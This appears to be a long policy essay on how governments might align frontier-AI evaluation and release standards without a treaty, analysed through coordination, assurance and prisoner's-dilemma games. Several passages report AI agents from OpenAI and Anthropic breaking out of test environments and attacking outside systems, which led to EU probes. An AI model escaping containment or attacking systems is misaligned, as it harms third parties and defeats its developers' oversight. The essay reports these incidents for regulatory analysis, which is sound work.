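# Coordinating international AI evaluation and release standards without a treaty

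## The regulators, the standards and the absence of a treaty

Several governments now test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a few can fine the companies that build them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models and offer them in many countries at once, so regulators in Seoul, Brussels and London are often examining the same model. No treaty obliges those regulators to run the same tests or set the same requirements before a model goes on sale. They may still end up doing so if one copies another, if several agree informally, or if each adopts a rule simply because it expects the others to adopt it too.

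### Evaluation standards and release standards

An evaluation standard is a shared rule for what to measure in a model, how to measure it and how to report the result. For example, two institutes can test the same model's cyber capability, meaning its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, on a simulated company network and get very different results because one allowed ten attempts and the other allowed one, or because only one switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse. A shared protocol would specify the simulated networks, the tools, the limits on time and computation, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on. Every institute would report the share of attempts in which the model took over the whole network, but the protocol would not define what share is too high.

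A release standard is a shared rule for what a developer must show or do before making a model available. One candidate is a fixed period of government access, and the United States has come close to setting one. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can choose to give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". This is looser than a 30-day wait because 30 days is a maximum and the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The number came out of bargaining, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, which reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days and the companies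 wanted 14. If the British and Japanese governments also asked for 30 days, the three governments would share a release standard without having to justify choosing 30 days over 25.

Governments can share evaluation standards without sharing release standards, or the reverse. They can run identical tests but disagree about what should happen after a bad result, or they can ask for the same 30 days before release but use the time for different tests. Evaluation standards seem easier to share, since adopting one doesn't delay anyone's product.

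### What each regulator may legally do

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers over frontier developers of any body in the West. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists them in order of severity. The office can demand documents from a developer. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer under scrutiny can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

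Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its approval before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the office's first choice, ahead of its harsher powers. Christoph adds that the unit responsible for the most advanced models is small, and that outside experts able to evaluate them are even scarcer. The office's first serious test came quickly, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the summer that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. By early December the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

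Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart but no legal power over developers. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, press reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan has promised to legislate where necessary, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro's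 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. CAISSI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. It cannot compel developers to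 do anything, and it does not control the 30-day access period. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. The order also states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

CAISSI has few resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments. The article also said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. Some technical work is still made public. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The House Science Committee (2026) has drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to establish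 a similar centre.

Washington relies mostly on promises from AI companies about their own conduct. On 29 September, several companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism in it. But the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, has opened an investigation into several AI developers under its existing powers.

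The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France do research and coordination, and have no authority of their own to delay a release. Japan's institute belongs to a government technology agency, and the country's 2025 AI law carries no fines. South Korea's is part of a state research institute, while the science ministry has the power to investigate and impose small fines under a law in force since January 2026. Singapore's is at a university. Canada's is in the federal industry department, and a bill to create a general AI law there lapsed in 2025. France's coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies, while the European Commission handles enforcement against frontier developers in France. All five belong, with the EU, the UK and the US, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which runs joint tests and publishes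 lists of good practice but cannot bind its members.

China is outside that network. Since 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required any company whose public-facing service could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A standards committee known as TC260 writes the technical requirements, including how many questions to test a model with and what share of its answers must be acceptable. These standards are officially recommendations, but companies use them to pass the assessment. China therefore already has evaluation and release standards that work together, though much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, and the rules do not cover models that a company has yet to offer to the Chinese public.

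Of these bodies, the Commission and the Chinese regulators have the clearest legal power to keep a frontier model off a market, while the institutes test what developers choose to share.

### Four ways to arrive at a common rule

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. Governments negotiate, sign and usually ratify it, and a state that breaks it violates a legal obligation to the other parties. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no protocol for testing frontier models or conditions for releasing them.

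Soft law consists of written, legally non-binding commitments between states or regulators, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. A government that breaks one suffers some embarrassment and perhaps loses some goodwill.

With parallel national law, each legislature passes its own statute, and the statutes are similar either by coincidence or because one legislature copied another. The EU and South Korea, for example, both attach duties to a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, although they chose different numbers. Each law is binding in its own jurisdiction, but neither government has an obligation to the other to keep its law in force.

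Convergence can also happen without anybody planning it. Suppose a developer prepares test results for the AI Office, because the office can fine it, and then sends the same file to the institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa. They find it easier to use that file than to ask for another, and after a few rounds the European format becomes the standard. Christoph hopes for something similar, in which European enforcement produces useful information that regulators elsewhere can build on.

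### Why no treaty is in prospect

The usual explanation for the absence of a treaty is that the governments that matter do not want one. Leicht makes this case in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. The United States is home to most frontier developers and can regulate them through its own institutions, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It wants trade concessions, military bases and help with export controls from allies instead. Verification would require a major sacrifice from both the US and China, since inspectors might need to see model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the training process, which both countries increasingly guard as strategic secrets. Middle powers have little leverage over either. Governments also keep discovering that AI matters more, or matters differently, than they thought, which reopens whatever their negotiators had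 settled. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed once AI became a political issue and heads of government took over from ministry advisers.

Leicht wrote before the incidents of 2026, and the essay's premise that the United States has no regulatory standard to export is now out of date. The country has had the beginnings of one since June, and CAISSI's official tasks include ensuring US dominance of international standards. CAISSI is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits Leicht's wider picture. A US delegation with that brief could happily see other countries adopt an American test but would have trouble adopting a European one.

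Leicht also argues that advocates of global AI governance treat it as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough arrangement would suit everyone, when the real obstacle is that interests conflict. If the same is true of tests and release conditions, shared expectations will not produce common standards either. It may be true only of release conditions.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, accept most of this diagnosis but still think a crisis could produce binding rules. Writing for Chatham House, a London research institute, they argue that a disaster shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would block them, and makes inaction a worse option than agreement. Their precedents include the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. Because rules made in a crisis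 work best when institutions and expertise already exist, they want governments to draft modular treaty texts now and keep them ready. Leicht also expects deals after a shock, but narrow ones that leaders improvise at late-night summits. Leicht's model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and did not last.

The precedents are weaker support for a treaty than they first appear, because in two of the three cases the crisis produced common rules by other means. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties within five months, the conventions on early notification and on assistance. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks, neither of which is a treaty. WannaCry, by Wilkinson and colleagues' own account, strengthened national cyber authorities and clarified norms of state behaviour.

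The summer of 2026 was a small test of the crisis view. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Information requests in Brussels, a voluntary accord in Washington and a consultation-heavy plan in London followed. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes bills that legislators in Britain and the US also introduced to ban superintelligence and seek international agreement on a ban. The British one is a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law. None of these measures binds governments to one another. This is only weak evidence against the crisis view, because the incidents were minor compared with Chernobyl. But its proponents should say roughly how bad a crisis has to be, because otherwise the lack of a binding agreement after a crisis could never count against the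 view.

Some analysts would not want a central regime even if governments offered one. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the technology is moving too fast for a single body to govern, and that many overlapping networks will adapt better and survive the failure of any one part. It cites the internet, where loose groups of engineers and other stakeholders agreed on common protocols with limited government involvement. The comparison is only partly helpful, because regulators have less immediate reason to conform. A computer that departs from the internet's protocols drops off the network at once, while a regulator that departs from its neighbours' tests may not notice any loss for years.

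### Meeting in New York

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these. A game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is how much a party values an outcome, usually written as a number. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a problem he had tried on a group of people in New Haven, Connecticut. Two people must meet in New York City on a certain day, but they have not been told where or when, have no prior understanding, and cannot communicate. Every combination of place and time is an equilibrium, because if one person will be there, the other does best to be there too. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another, since meeting is worth the same anywhere. Yet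 a majority of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it, usually because it stands out. Grand Central stood out to people from New Haven because their trains arrived there, so they could count on one another to think of it, even though it was no better a place to meet than the library. People from Tokyo might have gone somewhere else. Regulators in Brussels and Beijing could likewise find that different tests stand out on the same list.

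Besides having heard of the station, each person has to think that the other has heard of it and thinks the same of them. Game theorists call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This requirement is awkward for American policy, because foreign regulators cannot converge on a rule they have not read. The benchmarks under the June order are classified, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), by 10 September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

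Unlike Schelling's two strangers, regulators can talk to each other. They also care which rule is chosen, and some of them might do better by departing from it. A negotiated bargain picks one option and holds the parties to it, with penalties or with compensation for those who wanted something else. Shared expectations can also pick an option, but they can hold governments to it only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that a government that left it would be worse off. A common protocol for cyber tests could well be an equilibrium, since an institute that used a different one would get results that nobody could compare with their own. A 30-day access period might not be. If every other government asks for 30 days, the one that asks for none may get the newest models first, and perhaps the investment that comes with them.

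## Formal models of what regulators gain by matching one another

Whether a common rule can survive without enforcement depends on the payoffs, and four small tables cover most of the cases. In each, two regulators, A and B, choose at the same time, and nothing binds them to their choices. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a common protocol is worth to a government such as Korea's. Most of the results below depend only on the order of the payoffs, but a few also depend on their size.

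### Choosing between two protocols

In pure coordination, the regulators want to match and don't care which option they match on.

| | B uses protocol X | B uses protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses protocol X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses protocol Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

A cell in a table like this is an equilibrium if neither regulator would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both matching cells are equilibria, because a regulator that switched would lower its payoff from 3 to 0. The mismatched cells are not, because either regulator would gain by switching.

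In a third equilibrium, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, both regulators choose between X and Y at random, with equal odds, and match half the time. If A thinks B is equally likely to pick either protocol, A expects 1.5 from each and has no reason to prefer one. The same is true for B. The mixed equilibrium is a fair description of two regulators who each have no idea what the other will do, even though real regulators don't choose at random.

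Anything that makes one protocol stand out therefore doubles each regulator's expected payoff, from 1.5 to 3, and nobody has to police the result afterwards. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing in the narrow sense that a party that departs from the convention is immediately worse off, even if nobody retaliates. An American driver who switches to the left side of the road, for example, risks a collision whether or not police are present.

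In a distributional conflict, both regulators prefer a common standard to none but disagree about which one. Suppose X is an American protocol and Y a European one, and each regulator has already written software and trained staff for its own.

| | B uses protocol X | B uses protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses protocol X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses protocol Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching cells are still equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium is worse than before. If B picks X with probability q, A expects 3q from X and 2(1 − q) from Y, which are equal when q is 2/5. So B picks X, A's favourite, with probability 2/5, and by symmetry A picks it with probability 3/5. They both pick X with probability 3/5 × 2/5 and both pick Y with probability 2/5 × 3/5, so they match 48% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 1.2.

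A regulator that gave in would get a payoff of 2. Holding out for one's own protocol is therefore a bad gamble when both regulators do it, though each would still prefer that the other give in. If they could agree to let a coin toss they can both see decide which protocol to use, each would have an expected payoff of 2.5.

Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article, compares this problem to two cars arriving at a crossroads at the same time. One possible rule is that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens. Stein calls this "coordination for the powerful" because the same driver wins every time. Another is that the car on the right goes first, so who wins depends on the situation. Regulators could copy the second rule by letting the first institute with a working test for a given risk set the protocol for it. This would not be entirely neutral, since it favours the institutes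 with the most staff.

A focal point still works in a distributional conflict, because each government prefers matching on any protocol to not matching at all. But the protocol that stands out will suit one side better, so each government has a reason to make its own stand out. The American centre's official task of securing US dominance in international standards fits this incentive.

### Choosing whether to be strict

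A regulator loses little by adopting a common protocol if the other side fails to follow, but it can lose a lot by being strict. For example, a strict regulator might make developers repair a serious fault before release while a lax one lets them release anyway.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A regulator that is strict alone gets 0 because it bears the delay and is still harmed by the faulty model from across the border. The lax regulator gets 3 because it has the model early and still gets some protection from its neighbour's efforts. Both regulators do best when both are strict.

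Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one where both regulators are strict and one where both are lax, because a regulator that switched alone would fall from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 2 to 0 in the second. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If B is strict with probability p, A expects 4p from being strict and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from being lax, so A does better by being strict only when p is above 2/3.

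Stein thinks that when two states like the same outcome best, they will converge on it with little help, as long as each knows the other's preferences. For example, states began passing their own extradition laws in the early nineteenth century, setting out which offenders they would hand over. Some were content with an informal promise of reciprocity, while others wanted treaties as reassurance.

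This seems too optimistic for the table above. If A knows B's payoffs exactly but still thinks there is a 40% chance that B will be lax, perhaps because B's minister is about to lose an election, then strictness is worth 2.4 to A and laxity 2.6. A therefore chooses to be lax, and B has a reason to do the same if it can guess what A is thinking. Each regulator must be fairly confident that the other will be strict, not just that it would like to be, and a public, well-known standard can supply some of that confidence.

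The trust that A needs rises quickly with the reward for being lax alone. Call that reward t. Strictness pays when p is above 2/(6 − t), so at t = 3 the threshold is 2/3 and at t = 3.5 it is 4/5. At t = 4 it reaches certainty. Above 4 the game has changed, and at t = 5 it looks like this:

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A lax** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is strict, A gets 5 from being lax and 4 from being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 from being lax and 0 from being strict. A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both are lax and each gets 2, although each would get 4 if both were strict. A focal point doesn't help in a single round, because even if A expects B to be strict, A still gets more by being lax.

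Changing the payoffs can help. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) study what happens when states tie trade, where free riding is less tempting, to a shared good such as a stable climate. They conclude that, in theory, such a link can at best produce a coordination game. The table helps show why. A trade penalty worth 2 on any regulator that is lax while the other is strict lowers that regulator's payoff from 5 to 3, which restores the assurance game. Both regulators can then be strict in equilibrium, but both being lax is also an equilibrium, so each still has to expect the other to be strict.

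### Playing again, and catching breaches late

Regulators face the same choice with every new AI model, so a single-round game is misleading. Let the discount factor d be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose each regulator stays strict until the other breaches, then becomes lax permanently.

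Permanent strictness is then worth 4/(1 − d). A breach brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Strictness is worth at least as much as a breach when d is at least 1/3, so a regulator could keep its word even if it valued the next release only a third as much as the current one.

Slow detection makes strictness harder to sustain. If the other side takes k rounds to notice a breach, the cheat collects 5 each round before the payoff drops to 2, and strictness holds only if d to the power k is at least 1/3. For k = 4, d has to be about 0.76, and for k = 12 about 0.91. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a similar condition in continuous time. States can enforce a deal more easily if they care about the future, can spot violations quickly, gain little from cheating, and would do badly without a deal.

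The value of d depends on how much a government discounts the future and on the chance that the arrangement ends for reasons other than a breach, such as a new administration or a new type of model that the rules don't cover. If the government discounts by 10% a year and there is no such chance, it would stay honest even if breaches took ten years to surface. If there is also an even chance each year that the arrangement ends, d falls to 0.45, and the government would stay honest with a lag of one year but not two. The second case seems closer to the truth for AI.

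Repeating the prisoner's dilemma also makes each regulator's expectations about the other matter again. Take d = 1/2, and let each regulator choose at the outset either to be strict until the other breaches or to be always lax. Two conditionally strict regulators get 8 each in total, and two lax ones get 4 each. If one is conditionally strict and the other lax, the lax one gets 7 and the strict one gets 2. This is again an assurance game, and the conditional policy is the better choice when the probability that the other regulator follows it is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. With d = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 11%. A focal point that is useless for a single release could therefore matter a good deal for a long series of them.

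Stein doubts that states can rely on repetition to sustain cooperation. It works only if the players foresee no end to the game, and states know they can cease to exist. The stakes are also so high that no state will risk being the first to trust another. These objections carry weight in arms control but less in product regulation, because a regulator that loses one launch to a laxer neighbour still exists the following month. They would regain that weight if governments came to think that a single model might permanently decide which country leads.

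The punishment raises a more practical difficulty. Morrow points out that a state following tit-for-tat would often do better by not carrying out its threat. A government that answered a breach in Brussels by letting faulty models onto its own market would also be punishing its own public. Trade measures or an end to shared test results would be more believable threats, but the payoff after a breach would then no longer be 2, and the condition would have to be recalculated.

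### Which game states play

In the early 1980s, scholars of international relations used the prisoner's dilemma to model nearly everything. Stein objected, and separated prisoner's dilemmas from coordination problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, states must define cheating precisely and be able to detect it at once, which is why arms-control agreements and the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing deal, had such extensive monitoring. In a coordination problem, a convention is enough. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) extended this work by comparing the two games as the numbers of players, rounds and options change, and as power becomes more or less equal. The games have different implications for how formal an institution must be, how stable it is, and what a dominant state contributes. Snidal treated the two models as complements. On this view, a network with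 a small secretariat could oversee a common testing protocol, but it would be the wrong body to oversee a common release condition if that is a prisoner's dilemma.

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, thought that the main conflict lay within Stein's easier category. An outcome is efficient, or on the Pareto frontier, when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Both matching cells in the distributional table are efficient. Krasner found that in broadcasting, satellites and telephones, states disagreed over which efficient outcome to choose, and national power decided it. They seldom got stuck at an outcome that all of them disliked. Where power was lopsided and states didn't agree on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing by satellite, no common regime formed. Rules did emerge for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications,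 where no state could settle the matter alone, and they changed when the balance of power changed.

If frontier AI resembles remote sensing, the prospects are poor, because most of the developers are in two countries. But European regulators have a kind of power that the countries under the satellites lacked, because the Commission can refuse a company access to the European market, while a satellite can photograph a country without its permission.

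The tables so far assume that each regulator knows what each protocol is worth. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, drops this assumption. Two states must choose between two options without knowing whether one is better for both states or their interests conflict. Each has some private information and can send messages that don't themselves affect payoffs. Morrow's main result is that sharing information and dividing the gains interfere with each other, so an arrangement can solve one problem but not both.

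Suppose American and British institutes each try two ways of measuring how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. If the American staff find that the British method catches more, reporting it would improve the common standard but also settle the choice in Britain's favor. The British have the same motive to keep quiet about flaws in their own method. Because each side knows this, it discounts what the other reports.

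In Morrow's model, states can always coordinate by having one of them lead. The leader announces a choice, and the other state follows because matching is in its immediate interest, even without threats or the prospect of a long relationship. However, the follower withholds its information, since the leader would use it to get a better deal. A testing standard led by Washington might therefore be adopted quickly but be worse than it could have been. This is a serious drawback for evaluation, because the main reason to have several institutes is that they notice different things.

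Fearon argues that in almost any kind of cooperation, states first bargain over terms and then have to enforce them. There are always many ways to write an arms treaty or a trade deal, and the parties always rank them differently. He therefore treats coordination and the prisoner's dilemma as two phases of one process, and rejects the question of which game states play.

In Fearon's model, two states can implement either of two deals. Each state prefers a different one, and both lose something every day until one concedes. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to honour it. Patience makes a deal easier to sustain, for the reasons given above, but harder to reach. Patient states care more about the years of benefits from their preferred deal and less about the losses from delay, so they hold out longer.

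Disagreement over whose protocol to adopt can delay a deal for years. In Fearon's numerical example, where states do very badly without a deal and discount future payoffs by 10% a year, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium. With the payoffs from the distributional table (3 for one's own protocol, 2 for the other's, 0 for none), the same formula gives an average wait of two and a half years. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait is five years, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

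Fearon cautions that this result depends on there being only two possible deals. If the sides can keep offering compromises, there is no clear theoretical prediction about delay, and an obvious focal point could also speed up agreement. Another of Fearon's findings seems more useful for AI. The sides have less reason to hold out when a deal will benefit them for a shorter period, so a protocol that covers only the coming year's models should be easier to agree on than a permanent one. But both sides also have less future benefit to lose by breaking a short-lived deal, which matters for release conditions and hardly at all for a testing protocol that nobody wants to break.

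States have no reason to bargain hard over a deal they think they can't enforce, and Fearon expects them to skip the negotiation or sign something vague. An easy negotiation may therefore be a bad sign, because hard arguments over wording tend to happen when the wording will be binding.

### Companies that move and companies that lobby

Developers also affect whether regulation works, since they can obey a rule, dodge it, fight it or leave. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game within one country. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, a company complies or evades. If the company evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to foreign firms whose products affect its citizens. Finally, the company may withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China. The game can end in no regulation, compliance,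 partial evasion or withdrawal, depending on the costs of each move.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes when several countries regulate AI. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion. They may harmonise their rules. One large market may set the rule for everybody, as when the EU required USB-C chargers and Apple changed its phones worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own rules, even if companies then have to build separate products. Their journal article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes the underlying choice as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which activity moves to the place with the weakest rules, and fragmentation. They think fragmentation is most likely, with some harmonisation inside clubs of like-minded countries.

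In the strictness tables, t is the lax country's gain from arbitrage. If developers move there when its neighbour is strict, the country gains jobs and early access, which add t to its earlier payoff of 3. If t is small, the game is still an assurance game, but cooperation requires more trust; if t is above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the gain depends on which activity a rule covers. A condition on selling a model in Europe applies equally to a company in Paris and one in Dubai, so a company can avoid it only by staying out of the European market. A rule about training, or about models that a company uses only internally, is much easier to escape by moving. Regulators who attach their conditions to the sale are therefore less likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, provided that their market is too big to skip. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have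 delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe, so even the EU can't assume that its market is too big to skip.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that companies would move much. OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. The paper treats this warning as part of a wider belief, which it considers mistaken, that safety rules must slow a country down. It also calls the picture of China as a lawless refuge largely a myth. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the warning, though it could still be true. Even if no company moves, the threat can work because a regulator responds to the t it fears. Formal models offer little help in estimating t. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models to play users, developers and regulators, lists relocation and competition between regulators among its omissions.

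Capture is a different problem, in which a regulator acts on the industry's payoffs instead of the public's. Suppose both regulators care mainly about their companies' sales, so that each values both being lax at 4 and both being strict at 2. They will readily agree to be lax, leaving no dilemma for a treaty or a focal point to solve. Lancieri and colleagues describe the ultimate risk as rules converging because companies have persuaded every government to want the same weak ones. Convergence alone is therefore little evidence that regulators have solved the public's problem.

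Payoffs of this shape may also contain a dilemma that a regulator would miss if it judged each release separately. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are both unsafe do better in every round than two who are both safe. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome for both only when the risk of disaster accumulated over the whole race exceeds roughly 13%.

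*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private inspectors that governments license to oversee AI companies. Each inspector chooses whether to pay for good detection. Companies observe this choice before deciding whether to be safe, and some are safe only when the inspector is good. If the government pays inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, good inspectors deter companies from being unsafe, which leaves the inspectors with no income, so they stop paying for good detection. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss something they should have found.

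Funding for national institutes has a weakness similar to that of bounties. An institute whose tests have made developers careful will report few alarming results, so a finance ministry may conclude that the institute is wasting money. Two governments can adopt identical protocols while one puts in a tenth of the effort of the other, and their published results will still have the same format.

### Is it hard at all?

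All of this assumes that strictness is difficult to coordinate. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks why it would be. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet they keep building it because the race supposedly leaves them no choice. Grace finds it hard to believe that four such powerful and capable people could not arrange a mutual pause, or work out how to police it, if they decided they wanted one. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace asks what prevents this and whether anyone has seriously tried.

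Grace's post is about a pause in building dangerous AI, which is far more demanding than a common access period, and it is more a provocation than a worked argument. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who invokes the prisoner's dilemma without further explanation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states have a duty to regulate AI, comes close to doing this when it asserts that states face the dilemma. A proper answer to Grace would identify the payoff that makes laxity tempting, the breach that nobody could detect, or the terms on which the parties can't agree.

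*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development meets five conditions for a structural tragedy: many independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the others do, a better outcome if everyone cooperated, and weak enforcement. It adds that repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem, because that would require patience, an indefinite future and actions that everyone can observe, and AI lacks these. The point about observation is a good one, and the detection-lag condition shows how much it can matter. But the third condition distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, so anyone who doubts that AI is a prisoner's dilemma will probably doubt that condition too.

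*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both argue instead that a race to build superhuman AI is an assurance game, because the technology would endanger the winner as well. The second paper ranks the outcomes from best to worst as nobody racing, racing alone, everybody racing, and holding back alone, the same order as 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the table above. The disagreement with Dasdan is therefore largely about the value of racing alone. A government that thinks it could control what it built will put that value at 5, and one that thinks it couldn't will put it at 3 or lower. Besides catching faulty products, joint testing can change which game the governments are in by providing evidence about how controllable the models are.

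Grace's challenge succeeds if leaders believe what they say about the danger, but not if they privately expect to win safely. Leaders who believe in the danger need to trust each other and agree on terms, and people do solve such problems.

### Fitting tests and release conditions to the tables

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on game-theoretic scenarios, matches standard-setting to the two coordination games, the adoption of safe practices to the assurance game, and races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma. This is about right as a first guess, but evaluation and release each have parts that fit different games.

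The technical details of an evaluation are closest to pure coordination. Few ministers care whether a cyber test allows ten attempts or twelve, and every institute gains if the results are comparable. If there are many regulators rather than two, a few early adopters may be enough to bring in the rest. Larger choices about measurement benefit some parties more than others. Whoever owns the simulated network or question set that everyone else relies on saves money and gains influence. A compute threshold also determines which companies a law covers, so a country with a middling developer of its own will want the threshold set high. Still, Brussels and Seoul would lose little by keeping different thresholds, so neither has much reason to concede.

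Current American policy fits neither coordination table well. A government that keeps its benchmarks classified may gain nearly as much from testing independently as from matching other regulators, in which case its payoff for a mismatch is well above 0. It would then accept a common standard only on its own terms.

The incentives are different again for testing, because if Britain runs a thorough evaluation and shares the results, other governments can benefit without paying for it. A common protocol makes this easier because results from one country can be used in the others. Britain would probably go on testing alone rather than have nobody test, so this isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. But one or two institutes could end up testing for everyone, which would save money at the expense of the variety of views that Morrow's model suggests is already hard to preserve.

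The strictness tables also cover release conditions, and which table applies depends largely on the size of the market. If the EU alone asks for 30 days of access, most developers will grant it, because they want European customers. If a small country asks alone, developers can launch there late or never, and the country gets a payoff of 0. A common access period therefore depends on small countries trusting the large ones to ask for it too. Between large markets, the choice of table depends on how much a government gains by letting its own companies launch first. For a routine upgrade, a few weeks' lead may be worth more than the small extra safety, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. For a model that could plainly do damage across borders, the lead is worth less, because the lax country's own hospitals and banks are among the likely victims.

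The release conditions also differ in how easily other regulators can detect a breach. A model's release date is public, but hardly anyone outside can see when government access began, so a regulator could quietly cut the access period from 30 days to five for a favoured company. Publishing the start date would fix most of this, because other regulators would then know about a breach by the time of the release. A waived repair is much harder to detect. If one regulator finds a serious fault, accepts a promise to fix it later and tells nobody, the others may learn of it only when something goes wrong, perhaps several models later.

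## Formal models of how one standard comes to be expected

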